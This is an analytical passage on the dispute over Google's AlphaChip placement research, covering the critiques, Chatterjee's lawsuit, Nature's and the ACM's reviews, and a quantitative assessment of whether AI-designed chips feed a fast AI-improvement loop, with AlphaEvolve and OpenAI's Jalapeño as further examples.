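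MediaTek also does business with Google. Lee reported for Reuters in May 2026 that MediaTek was designing custom AI chips for Google, and Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* lists it as a design partner for the eighth-generation TPUs. These reports came well after MediaTek's 2024 statement, so they do not show that the relationship influenced the statement, but a supplier has little to gain from criticising a customer's research.

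Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software, has drawn a different conclusion. Thomas Andersen, its vice president for AI and machine learning, discussed reinforcement learning in *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, a panel that Semiconductor Engineering published in April 2026. He said people had tried it in the core algorithms of design software, but it "hasn't really panned out". He saw no reason to assume that AI would do better than other techniques on a problem such as placing millions of objects. Synopsys was therefore concentrating on using AI for work that people do by hand, such as debugging.

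Andersen gave no test results and did not mention AlphaChip. He was speaking at a conference held by his employer, Synopsys, which sells placement software that a successful learned placer would threaten. But Synopsys's *How Chip Design Was Revolutionized by AI-Enhanced Game Play* (2023) names him as one of three engineers who set out to apply reinforcement learning to chip design after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion Go player in 2016.

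Synopsys still promotes the technique for a different job, choosing the settings of design tools. Koelling (2025) explains in *What is AI-Driven Chip Design?*, on the company's website, that these tools have too many settings for engineers to try every combination, and that AI can search for good ones. The learning program adjusts the tool, and a conventional algorithm still places the components. Andersen's remark fits this division of labour, which also suits Synopsys commercially because it sells conventional algorithms.

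In March 2026 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described a reinforcement-learning system that lays out a chip's building blocks, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Nvidia uses it when moving to a new manufacturing process, which suggests that the system designs small reusable cells rather than arranging the macros of a particular block. Dally was speaking at Nvidia's own conference, and Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI. If his account is right, at least one company besides Google uses reinforcement learning to lay out commercial chips, but for a much smaller task than the one in dispute.

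## The inquiries by Google, Nature, a California court and the ACM

Google, *Nature*, a California court and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes *Communications of the ACM*, have looked into complaints about the AlphaChip research or the argument over it. Both sides cite these inquiries to support their technical claims. Goldie and colleagues point to Google's publication committee and *Nature*'s second review, while Markov points to a former Google manager's sworn allegations. But most of the inquiries dealt with narrower questions, such as whether an employee had behaved badly or whether a lawsuit could go ahead.

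### Google's internal reviews

The former manager is Satrajit Chatterjee, who led the *Stronger Baselines* study. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) gives the most detailed public account of what happened inside Google. It is his side of a lawsuit against his former employer. He swore that it was true, but he presents many of its statements, especially those about other people's motives, as his beliefs rather than first-hand knowledge.

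Chatterjee has a doctorate in computer science, specialising in chip-design software, and had worked at Intel before he joined Google in 2018. Part of his team's job was to find out whether Google could sell the placement method, known internally as Morpheus, to other firms. In mid-2020 the team reported that commercial placers were competitive with it. That October he sent Dean, Goldie and others results in which annealing reliably beat the learning system. In November he wrote to several managers that members of the Morpheus team doubted its central claim, and in the emails that followed he raised the possibility of fraud.

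By his account, Google then dealt with the matter in five separate reviews:

| Date | Who reviewed it | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Chatterjee's team | How does annealing compare with the learning system? | Similar on most blocks, annealing better on crowded ones |
| February to April 2021 | Employee Relations | Had Chatterjee behaved unprofessionally? | Written warning |
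| October to November 2021 | Employee Relations | Were there problems with his team's experiments? | No breach of company policy |
| November 2021 to March 2022 | A committee of Google staff | Should Google publish *Stronger Baselines*? | No |
| March 2022 | Employee Relations | Had he alleged fraud again? | Dismissal |

Of these, only the March 2021 study was meant to compare placers, in order to reconcile the two teams' results. It also found that annealing finished sooner. According to the complaint, Joe Jiang, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, reran the experiments and got consistent results. The complaint does not identify the blocks, but they were probably Google's own, because the work on public circuits began only that June. If so, the study is important evidence about blocks that the San Diego group could not test. A tie on most of them would mean that the learning system did no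 better or worse than annealing there. Annealing's lead on the crowded blocks fits Markov's argument that a coarse grid does most harm where there is little free space.

The complaint also quotes a result from *Stronger Baselines* that answers one of Google's main objections to the later San Diego work, that the learning system was not pre-trained. The team pre-trained the system for 48 hours on the same blocks it was about to place, then fine-tuned it for six more. It still did not beat six hours of annealing, even though training on the test blocks should have helped it.

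### The complaint's version of the 2020 comparison

Chatterjee's emails describe a comparison of Morpheus, human engineers and two commercial placers on 20 blocks. This appears to be the blind study of May 2020. According to Goldie and colleagues, the learning system beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 in that study and the other 15 to 1.

Chatterjee alleges three flaws in the Morpheus team's comparison. First, more than a third of the runs of Cadence's CMP failed, and the team counted them as losses for CMP without finding out why they failed. Second, the team ran both commercial tools at their default settings. Third, it adjusted its own method for each block, so its 13 first places came from eight different variants.

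These flaws could matter a great deal. Goldie and colleagues do not say whether the learning system's score against CMP was 13 to 4 or 15 to 1. If seven of CMP's 20 runs failed and each counted as a win for the learning system, removing them would reduce 13 to 4 to 6 to 4, which is hardly a lead. It would reduce 15 to 1 to 8 to 1, which is still a clear lead. Trying several variants could have a similar effect. A team that makes three layouts of a block and submits the best will beat an equally good rival with a single layout three times out of four, which is about the same rate as 13 wins in 17 untied contests (76%). The blinding would not have prevented either problem.

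The allegations are not entirely consistent. One of Chatterjee's emails gives Morpheus 13 first places out of 20, while the November 2020 memorandum says it won in only half the cases. His manager at the time, Anand Babu, wrote that the two commercial tools together had almost as many first places as Morpheus. Ties for first place might explain some of this. It is also unclear how many variants the team tried on each block. Using a different variant for each block is legitimate if the aim is to lay out a particular chip, but the *Nature* paper presents one method, and a win for a group of variants is weaker evidence for that method than a win for the method alone.

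### The refusal to publish and the dismissal

In its April 2021 warning, Google accused Chatterjee of making "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct, and of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire". Google also lowered his performance rating and barred him from promotion that year. He denies using those phrases and says Employee Relations never asked him about the substance of his concerns. If that is right, Google judged his allegations not credible without examining the experiments behind them.

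Some of his colleagues had defended him. Eli Collins, a vice president, wrote in the November 2020 emails that he saw researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them, and a sceptic with rational worries about overselling to a partner. He saw no cheating or bullying. Five months later Collins, as the manager, delivered the warning.

The publication committee considered only a technical question, and decided that the experiments in *Stronger Baselines* did not support the manuscript's conclusions. On 3 March 2022 its chair, Jon Orwant, told Chatterjee that it would not look into whether the *Nature* authors had behaved improperly, and referred him to Employee Relations. Chatterjee believes that nobody at Google ever investigated that question. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google, has said that the company "thoroughly vetted" the *Nature* paper, without saying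 how.

Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent, but according to the complaint, Orwant was in Dean's reporting line, and Jay Yagnik, the executive who set up the committee, reported directly to Dean. Dean was the senior author of the paper that the manuscript criticised. If the complaint is right, the committee was not independent in the usual sense, though it may still have judged the manuscript correctly.

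Goldie and colleagues date the refusal to February 2022, while Chatterjee says the committee told him of it on 23 March. In an email of 18 February he was already arguing against holding the manuscript back until the team had run more experiments, so the committee may have refused in February and confirmed its decision a month later.

On 23 March Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Google then dismissed him. The complaint dates the dismissal to 23 May, which must be an error, probably for 23 March, because he filed the suit on 6 May. He denies leaking the manuscript, which became public on 28 March.

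### The lawsuit

Chatterjee sued Google in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County for lost pay and punitive damages. After Google won the dismissal of some earlier claims, two remained: that it had retaliated against him as a whistleblower, and that it had fired him in breach of public policy.

He alleges that Google's claims about Morpheus were fraudulent. He says they could have misled a chip-design software company, which he calls Company S, into a cloud-computing contract worth about $120 million, and could have inflated Alphabet's share price. He also says they broke promises about scientific standards that Google had made to shareholders in its published AI principles.

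Chatterjee's strongest documents on Company S are emails from September 2020 about what to tell the company after the comparison. Goldie suggested saying that Morpheus had compared favourably overall, and that Google did not want to focus on turning it into a product. She wrote that Company S would then assume that Morpheus "doesn't compare *that* favorably". Chatterjee reads this as an attempt to withhold the truth from a customer. The email is weak evidence for his reading, since someone trying to pass Morpheus off as a breakthrough would not have wanted Company S to assume that. But it suggests that Goldie knew, nine months before the *Nature* paper appeared, that the method's lead over a commercial tool was modest.

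In the same email, she wrote that the team had no evidence either way on whether Morpheus worked on blocks other than those from Google's own AI chips, and she recommended making no claim about it. This careful position fits the later San Diego results, in which the method did badly on two circuits unlike Google's blocks.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the allegations were an academic dispute, "a disagreement between scientists", and so an internal matter. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports that Judge Frederick Chung rejected this argument in a tentative ruling in July 2023. He reasoned that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, and that Chatterjee had adequately supported the claim that Google dismissed him for refusing to take part in something unlawful.

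At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would be legally sufficient. Even a win at trial would not have shown that the *Nature* paper was wrong, because California's whistleblower law required Chatterjee to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation, not that there had been one. No court has ruled on the science. Markov wrote in late 2024 that the fraud allegations "still stand", which could only mean that nobody had withdrawn or disproved them in court.

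Google's side relies on a June 2022 sworn statement by Courtney Laster, who handled the first Employee Relations inquiry. According to Laster, Chatterjee said he suspected that Goldie and Mirhoseini's research was fraudulent but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Goldie and colleagues present this as an admission that he had no reason to believe fraud had occurred. That goes further than the words they quote, because a person can have reasons for a suspicion without having evidence that would prove it.

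Chatterjee denies the admission, also under oath. He says that the written warning misquoted him and that he told Employee Relations so in a written statement in late 2021. In February 2021, during the first inquiry, he had sent Laster the memorandum and the emails that set out his concerns. He is therefore less likely to have said that he had nothing to support them, but he may well have conceded that he could not prove anyone had intended to deceive. The distinction matters because an unfair comparison or an omitted result can mislead readers without the intention to deceive that fraud requires.

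### Nature's second review

On 20 September 2023, more than two years after publishing the paper, *Nature* said in an editor's note that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The next day it retracted Kahng's accompanying commentary. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* reports that Kahng, who had also reviewed the paper, had changed his assessment of it. He had written in the commentary that the results "seem magical", and that the authors' plan to release their code was therefore invaluable. According to the retraction notice, new information about Google's methods had since come to light.

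The commentary expressed Kahng's opinion, so its withdrawal does not show that *Nature* had turned against the paper, though it is sometimes taken that way. It shows that Kahng, a well-informed reviewer, no longer trusted the results. His group had already published its own tests, so the retraction adds little further evidence.

*Nature* also sent the paper out for a second round of peer review. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal could not discuss the specifics while the review was under way. The public account of the outcome comes mostly from the paper's authors. They say that in April 2024 Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, wrote to them that the best course was to publish an addendum rather than a correction, because "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed its note without explanation and published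 the addendum.

The addendum gave the method its current name, AlphaChip, and described steps that the paper had left out. The most disputed step was using initial positions to even out the clusters of standard cells. The addendum supported this step with the test on one sixth-generation TPU block. Google released its pre-trained model at the same time.

In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov writes that the addendum mostly repeats what Goldie and Mirhoseini had said in March 2023, and that a result on one confidential block supports no firm conclusion. He also objects that Google did not say what the released model was trained on, so it might have been tested on circuits it had already seen. This is a reasonable worry about any good result the model achieves, but it does not weaken the San Diego results of 2025. Google's model did worse than the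 human experts on the larger circuits in that study, and prior exposure to them could only have helped it.

Goldie and colleagues describe the review as a complete vindication, and say *Nature* found Markov's concerns "entirely without merit". The outcome was good for them. The editors had set out to examine the performance claims and could have corrected or retracted the paper, but did neither. If they had found invented or falsified figures, an addendum would have been a very strange response. But Goldie and colleagues quote only one remark from the editor, and it is milder than their summary of it. Some of the criticism evidently had merit too, since the addendum disclosed a step that critics had complained was left out.

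The *Nature* paper could also need little correction and still be a poor guide to which method is best, because every figure in its main table could be accurate for the five TPU blocks while a well-tuned annealer or a commercial placer did better on the same blocks. The second review did not lead to a published comparison of that kind, or to results for the TPU layouts that outsiders could check. Markov argues that this breaks the journal's own rules, which require authors to make data and code promptly available to readers. He adds that *Nature* accepted the paper on condition of such a release. *Nature* evidently accepted less than he thinks the rules demand, as journals often do when the data are a company's secrets.

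### The ACM and Markov's article

Markov released his critique as a preprint in June 2023. The ACM published a revised version in its magazine in late 2024, after *Nature* had closed its investigation. In it, Markov alleges cherry-picking, misreporting and probable contamination of test data in the *Nature* paper, and says that errors in the study's conduct, analysis and reporting have substantially undermined the paper's integrity.

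Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* and in a letter the magazine published in December 2024. In the letter, they called the article a rehash of unreviewed arguments and said it contained thinly veiled allegations of fraud. In a response printed with the letter, James Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, invited them to submit their technical reply for peer review. The offer was fair, since they had dismissed the San Diego study of 2023 and *Stronger Baselines* for lacking peer review.

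The ACM later placed an expression of concern at the top of Markov's article, warning readers that the article's content and the transparency of its disclosure were under investigation. An expression of concern is not a finding that an article is wrong. The notice was still there in 2026.

The article itself shows the problem with disclosure. It compares the work of three groups that it calls "nonoverlapping": the *Nature* team, the *Stronger Baselines* team and the San Diego group. It says that findings are more trustworthy when different groups agree on them. Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, but the article's reference list credits that paper only to "Bae, S. et al.", and its closing acknowledgement praises the team's hard work and dedication to science. Goldie and colleagues say Markov admitted his co-authorship on LinkedIn when asked, then deleted the post. They also object that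 he did not disclose his senior position at Synopsys.

This omission matters more than in an ordinary research paper because the article contains no new experiments. Markov is evaluating existing studies, and readers needed to know that one of them was his own. The groups are also less separate than the article suggests, since Kahng was Markov's doctoral supervisor and later wrote a textbook on chip layout with him.

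A November 2024 news story about AlphaChip in Communications of the ACM had the same omission. It quoted Markov at length as an expert and former University of Michigan professor, cited the leaked manuscript, and named Synopsys among the commercial vendors, but did not mention that Markov had co-written the manuscript or that he worked for Synopsys.

None of this changes the San Diego measurements, which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues made without Markov and which the ACM notice does not cover. The investigation's outcome will mainly affect how far to trust Markov's reading of evidence that others cannot see, especially his account of the unpublished tests on TPU blocks.

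### Interests on every side

Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of the dispute has something to gain or lose from it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their *Nature* coauthors built their reputations partly on the method, and the first two have since founded a chip-design company. Google has a commercial interest in appearing to lead in AI, and Chatterjee's account of the Company S negotiations suggests how much such a reputation could be worth. Dean had authority over people who decided whether Google would publish criticism of the *Nature* paper.

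On the other side, Kahng had RePlAce to defend. Markov had a manuscript to defend, and his employer sold competing software. Chatterjee was seeking damages, and his case was stronger if his doubts about the research were reasonable.

Declarations of interest would not show some of the pressure on researchers. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a Google researcher who worked on the annealing experiments, asked Chatterjee to take his name off the report. Yazdanbakhsh did so at the request of his manager, James Laudon, who was a co-author of the *Nature* paper. In June 2021 Yazdanbakhsh asked to be put back and wrote that he feared retaliation. Chatterjee alleges that Google later refused him a promotion because of the time he had spent on *Stronger Baselines*.

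Communications of the ACM reported in March 2023 that some experts outside Google did not want to speak openly because the company controls so much of the research support that academic computer scientists depend on. The public critics may therefore not represent expert opinion, since they may largely be people who have tenure, work on a rival product or are involved in a lawsuit.

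## What the dispute shows about AI improving AI hardware

Google's researchers have long presented AlphaChip as a step toward a feedback loop in which AI-designed chips would speed up AI, and the faster AI would design better chips. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that chips had driven progress in AI and that AlphaChip "returns the favor". If such a loop were strong enough, AI could improve much faster than its past record suggests. The loop's strength depends on how much better the chips get, how much that helps the next design, and how long each round takes.

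### The feedback argument

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, improve chip technology, or expand chip production. AlphaChip belongs to the chip technology loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the hardware loops could eventually become very fast, but expect them to start more gradually than the software loop. New software can run as soon as it is written, but new chips have to be manufactured first.

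OpenAI (2026) makes a commercial version of the argument, which it calls a flywheel. Better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, which allows better models. Better models attract more customers, whose money pays for the next generation of infrastructure. Most of this cycle would work even if people designed every chip. When AI is used in chip design, the models also help improve the hardware that later models will run on.

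A loop of this kind doesn't have to accelerate. Suppose AI makes chips better by g percent, and each 1% improvement in chips lets AI add another k percent in the next round. The total improvement is

g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With g = 4 and k = 0.1, the total is 4.4%. With k = 0.5 it is 8%. The improvements stop shrinking from round to round only if k reaches 1. The AlphaChip dispute is about g, the size of one improvement, but a forecast of runaway progress also needs a high k.

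For AlphaChip, k is probably close to zero. San Diego estimates that fine-tuning the network on one block costs about $2,100, so 4% cheaper computing would save Google about $84 per block. Faster chips also don't fix one of the method's main weaknesses, which is that its proxy cost omits timing. A better language model doesn't help much either, because AlphaChip's network is separate from Google's Gemini models and learns from chip blocks. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, so better TPUs can improve Gemini without noticeably improving AlphaChip.

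Engineers were using chips to design chips long before AlphaChip, because annealers and commercial placers also run on processors. Cheng and colleagues report that their annealing run on Ariane takes about 11 hours on an Intel Xeon Gold 6148 server processor and about 3 hours on a newer AMD EPYC 9684X, so better hardware made the same search almost four times as fast. The chip industry's past rate of progress already includes this feedback, and AlphaChip strengthens it only to the extent that it improves on the tools engineers already had.

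### What a better layout is worth

On the five TPU blocks in the *Nature* paper, the learning system's layouts used 13.59 watts in total, 3.8% less than the 14.12 watts the engineers' layouts used. Most of that saving came from block 2. On the other four blocks together, the saving was just under 1%.

Even 3.8% is probably too high for a whole chip. Some of an accelerator's power goes to its memory chips and its links to other chips, and macro placement barely affects either. Google also took the figures before final routing.

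The San Diego results of 2025 point the other way. The table shows how much less power the best rival program used than Google's pre-trained model, leaving out the human layouts:

| Circuit | 45nm | 12nm | 7nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| BlackParrot | 3.1% | 5.1% | about 2% |
| MemPool | 3.6% | 8.2% | 4.2% |

The average is about 3%. Choosing the best rival in each test favours the rivals somewhat, but CMP was the best or tied for best in at least six of the nine tests, so a company that bought CMP would have got most of the saving. These figures can't be subtracted from Google's 3.8% because the circuits and baselines differ. They suggest that the choice between good placement methods usually changes a block's power by a few percent in either direction.

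Google's deployment figures are harder to convert into power savings, because they cover only wirelength, and shorter wires don't save a fixed amount of power. On MemPool at 12nm, CMP's layout had 14% shorter wires than the pre-trained model's and used 8.2% less power. On Ariane at 7nm, CMP's wires were 17% shorter, but power was almost the same. At those rates, the 6.2% cut in wirelength that Google reports for Trillium would save between almost nothing and about 3.5% of a block's power.

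Google's gains from one TPU generation to the next are far larger. The company announced Trillium in May 2024 as over 67% more energy-efficient than TPU v5e, and Ironwood in April 2025 as delivering twice Trillium's performance per watt. In terms of the energy needed for the same work, the steps compare as follows:

| Change | Compared with | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip layouts, if the *Nature* result held for a whole chip | Google engineers' layouts | 3.8% less |
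| Trillium | TPU v5e | 40% less |
| Ironwood | Trillium | 50% less |

Gains in efficiency multiply, so logarithms give the fairest comparison. Using 3.8% less power means doing 1.039 times as much work per unit of energy, and

ln 1.039 / ln 1.67 ≈ 0.075

On this generous estimate, AlphaChip's lead over the engineers was about 7.5% of the improvement from v5e to Trillium. The two chips taped out 26 months apart, according to Google's dates, so the lead equals about two months of progress at that rate.

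Even this overstates what AlphaChip adds to the pace of progress. Google used its layouts in both chips, so a constant lead over the engineers would cancel out when the two generations are compared. If AlphaChip made every TPU 4% better, each generation would still improve on the last by the same factor and arrive no sooner. AlphaChip would raise the growth rate only if its lead kept widening. Google reports that AlphaChip's lead in wirelength widened by three percentage points between v5e and Trillium, but that is very little beside a 40% fall in energy.

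Most of the gains between TPU generations have other sources. Google attributed Trillium's 4.7-fold rise in peak speed per chip over v5e to a faster clock and larger matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic. Number formats also affect peak speed. Google rates Ironwood at about 4.6 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) with 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists TPU 8t, the eighth-generation training chip, at 12.6 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. Much of that 2.7-fold increase may come from the format, because hardware built for 4-bit numbers can often do about twice as many operations with them as with 8-bit numbers.

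### How much time a faster placer saves

Google DeepMind says AlphaChip produces layouts in hours instead of "weeks or months of human effort", and that this has accelerated the TPU design cycle. Finishing a chip sooner would be a benefit even if its layout were no better. But speeding up one step shortens a project only by the time the rest of the work would have spent waiting for it.

If a chip takes two years to design and all other work waits during six weeks of macro placement, eliminating those six weeks would shorten the design time by 6%. In practice, other work usually continues in parallel, so the saving would be smaller. Engineers would still have to check each layout, which can take days with commercial tools.

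The share is even smaller if manufacturing and testing are included. Trillium taped out in October 2022, and Google announced it 19 months later. If the two-year design period is about right, the whole process took about 43 months, and six weeks is about 3% of that.

Google might use the time saved to try more floorplans instead of taping out earlier. If engineers can try ten floorplans in the time two used to take, they may find a better one, or change the circuit late in the project without delaying it. Part of the benefit would then be a better chip, so adding the full time saved to the full power saved would count that part twice.

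Time savings are also a weaker argument for AlphaChip than for some of its rivals. In the San Diego tests, human experts and CMP finished far sooner than the pre-trained model. If weeks of manual placement were delaying TPUs, a commercial placer such as CMP might also have removed the delay, although Google's engineers may not have been satisfied with its layouts.

Companies can sometimes save much more time by reusing a chip rather than designing a new one. Google's TPU 8i Max, announced in November 2026, puts two existing TPU 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware reports that this doubles compute and memory bandwidth, and that Google says its modular approach can deliver specialised systems in months instead of years.

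### AlphaEvolve and a TPU arithmetic circuit

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is closer to the loop in the feedback argument because it uses Gemini. Engineers give it a program and a way to score changes automatically. Gemini models propose new versions, AlphaEvolve scores them, and it bases further proposals on the best ones.

In their white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues report giving the AI system the code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit and asking it to reduce area and power without changing what the circuit computes. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the result was correct, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

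AlphaEvolve proposed the change, while people chose the circuit, set the goal and checked the answer. The white paper doesn't say how much area or power the change saved. It reports that the synthesis software, which runs later in the process, independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve. The benefit was catching the waste earlier, when engineers could still act on it.

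The case is therefore weak evidence of better hardware, but good evidence that a language model could make a correct change to production chip code in 2025. Unlike AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve can use a better Gemini for the next circuit if Google trains one on better TPUs, so its k could be well above zero even though its first g was tiny.

The same white paper reports larger gains from software. AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. These percentages are no more impressive than the power savings in the placement dispute, but Google can apply the software changes to machines it already owns, without manufacturing new chips.

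### What AI did on OpenAI's Jalapeño

In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its chip for inference (running trained models), with Broadcom, a chip company that did much of the physical implementation. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, co-wrote the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip.

OpenAI's clearest measurements concern small arithmetic circuits. According to 金融界's *OpenAI发布技术报告，称其模型助AMD旗舰GPU关键IP模块PPA指标最高改善14%* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI engineers began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. The models improved adders and multipliers in the chip's vector unit, and the circuits in its matrix unit that multiply lists of low-precision numbers and sum the results. Compared with a human baseline, OpenAI's presentation showed a 56% improvement in a 16-bit multiplier and a matrix unit with 10% less area, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips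 2026* (2026).

The 56% figure refers to PPA (power, performance and area). A single percentage for three different quantities means little without the formula that combines them. The area figure is easier to interpret. If the matrix units filled 30% of the chip, making them 10% smaller would free 3% of its area for more circuits, a useful gain similar in size to those disputed in macro placement.

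OpenAI has also published measurements of the whole chip. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems on three open models. Shan, Xie and Nanos of SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, visited OpenAI's laboratories and tested the chip on their own benchmark. Their report, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test on several open models.

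But these results compare complete products, so they don't show what AI contributed to the design. Jalapeño differs from Nvidia's chips in its memory, its network and the way it keeps data close to the circuits that use it, and it serves a narrower purpose. A team without AI might have gained much of the same advantage from the same architecture. To measure AI's share, OpenAI would need a version of the chip with the human-designed circuits, or at least estimates of the whole chip's power and speed with each set of circuits.

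### Whether AI halved Jalapeño's development time

Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI cut the typical chip development timeline in half. The comparison is with chip projects in general, so the reduction includes the effects of everything unusual about this one.

How long the project took depends on where the count begins. OpenAI says nine months from initial design to tape-out. ServeTheHome counts those months from the first RTL, the circuit's detailed description in a hardware language, and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out, which they still consider extremely fast.

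OpenAI says AI helped engineers explore designs and measure and check each change faster. ServeTheHome reports that this let the team make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. That could plausibly save a lot of time, since engineers normally have to stop changing a design well before tape-out so that others can check it. But OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software teams, and says its models accelerated only "parts of" the design and optimisation. Shan and colleagues mention money, pragmatic design choices and a strong team as well as AI.

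If AI alone cut the chip's design period from 18 months to nine, it shortened the whole project by 23%. OpenAI plans to begin deploying the chip at the end of 2026, about 30 months after it started hiring, and the project would otherwise have taken 39 months. Macro placement could not save nearly that much time. The whole project shrank by a smaller share than the design period because AI did not speed up hiring or fabrication, and the chip still needed about a year of manufacturing, testing and preparation after tape-out.

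Jalapeño contributes less directly to the feedback loop than a TPU does. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. Cheaper inference can still help AI development. For example, developers can use inference to generate the answers that models learn from in reinforcement learning, or to run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments. Using Jalapeño for inference could also free other chips for training.

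The most direct feedback so far may be in Jalapeño's software. OpenAI used its latest models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out the heaviest operations on a chip. For selected parts of one open model, these ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts, though OpenAI says the whole model did not speed up by that much. A better model can write a better kernel and then run on it within days, avoiding the delay of designing a new chip.

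### The work with AMD and on open processors

OpenAI has since applied its models to AMD's chips. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, suggests that the whole graphics processor improved by 14%, but 金融界 reports a gain of up to 14% on a key block of the design. Even if the gain were entirely a power saving, a 14% gain on a block that uses a tenth of the chip's power would cut the chip's total power use by only 1.4%.

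AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent for manufacture, according to OpenAI. If so, this is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, since AMD has its own experts and would lose a lot of money on a faulty chip. But AMD supplies OpenAI with chips, so it isn't impartial. Its use of the changes also doesn't show that conventional tools couldn't have found them, and the same objection applies to Google's use of AlphaChip.

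Ferreira also reports the claim that the work condensed a year of chip development into under five months. As with Jalapeño, this claim compares the time taken with how long the work would normally have taken, and nobody can rerun the project without AI to check.

Tests on open processors may eventually reveal more about the loop. OpenAI has had its models improve cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processors, and design one from a specification. According to 金融界, OpenAI uses such tests to compare successive generations of its models. Estimating k requires this comparison. If a new model improves the same core much more than the last one did, progress in AI is feeding into chip design. Outsiders can also repeat the test on open cores and run ordinary optimisation software on the same design, which they have never been able to do with the TPU blocks.

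### Ricursive

Ricursive Intelligence, Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, is trying to build the feedback loop by having AI design chips much faster, so that AI models and the chips they run on can improve together. Investors valued the company at $4 billion within about two months of its debut.

Ricursive had no chip to compare with anyone else's at that point, so its valuation reflected what investors expected. Those expectations were presumably based partly on AlphaChip's reputation, which is why the dispute matters here. If Google's account is right, the founders have already improved several generations of a major AI chip. If the San Diego results hold for TPU blocks too, the founders have shown that they can get a learning system into production, which is difficult, but not that it beats commercial chip-design software.

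Ricursive could fail to improve on CMP's layouts and still save its customers months on other design steps. Writing the circuit description, checking it and fixing its timing take far more engineering time than placing macros. A fair test would give Ricursive and an experienced team using commercial tools the same specification, then compare the time, the cost and the finished chips.

### What follows if Google is right, or its critics are

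If Google is right, AlphaChip is a case of AI improving the hardware that trains AI. Based on the *Nature* figures, it reduces power by at most about 4% compared with human engineers' layouts and saves perhaps a few weeks of schedule. Google spends billions of dollars on computing, so it can recover the cost of the research from a saving of 1%. But a one-off improvement of this size would hardly change a forecast of AI progress, because it is small compared with the gains from one TPU generation to the next and does little to improve AlphaChip itself.

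If the critics are right, Google could have got equal or better layouts from annealing or commercial software. AlphaChip would then have contributed nothing to the loop, or made it slightly worse if Google used its layouts where another method's would have saved another few percent. TPUs would still have improved greatly over the same years, because larger matrix units, better memory and new manufacturing processes did not depend on the placement tool. Google might have lost very little, because its engineers could still reject a bad layout.

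The difference between these two outcomes is only a few percent of a chip's power. That matters a great deal to chip designers and to the reputations of the people involved, but it has little bearing on how fast AI can improve its own hardware. AlphaChip doesn't prove that the hardware loop is already strong, because its gain is disputed and would be too small even if it weren't. Nor do AlphaChip's poor results in San Diego show that AI can't speed up chip design. Language models now work on different parts of the process, and the evidence from Jalapeño, though mostly OpenAI's own, suggests larger time savings than a macro placer could offer.

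AlphaChip is also a narrow optimiser. Google's engineers choose the block, the cost function and the limits on congestion, and they decide whether to use the result. The system cannot decide to redesign a memory, ask for more computing power or start work on the next TPU. Any gain from it, like a gain from annealing, requires no autonomous AI, so a rule restricting autonomous AI agents might not affect this kind of progress. Even if Google were entirely right in the dispute, that would not be evidence that AI can run a chip project by itself. AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's models can rewrite a circuit as well as arrange its parts, but in the cases described here people still chose the targets and approved the designs.
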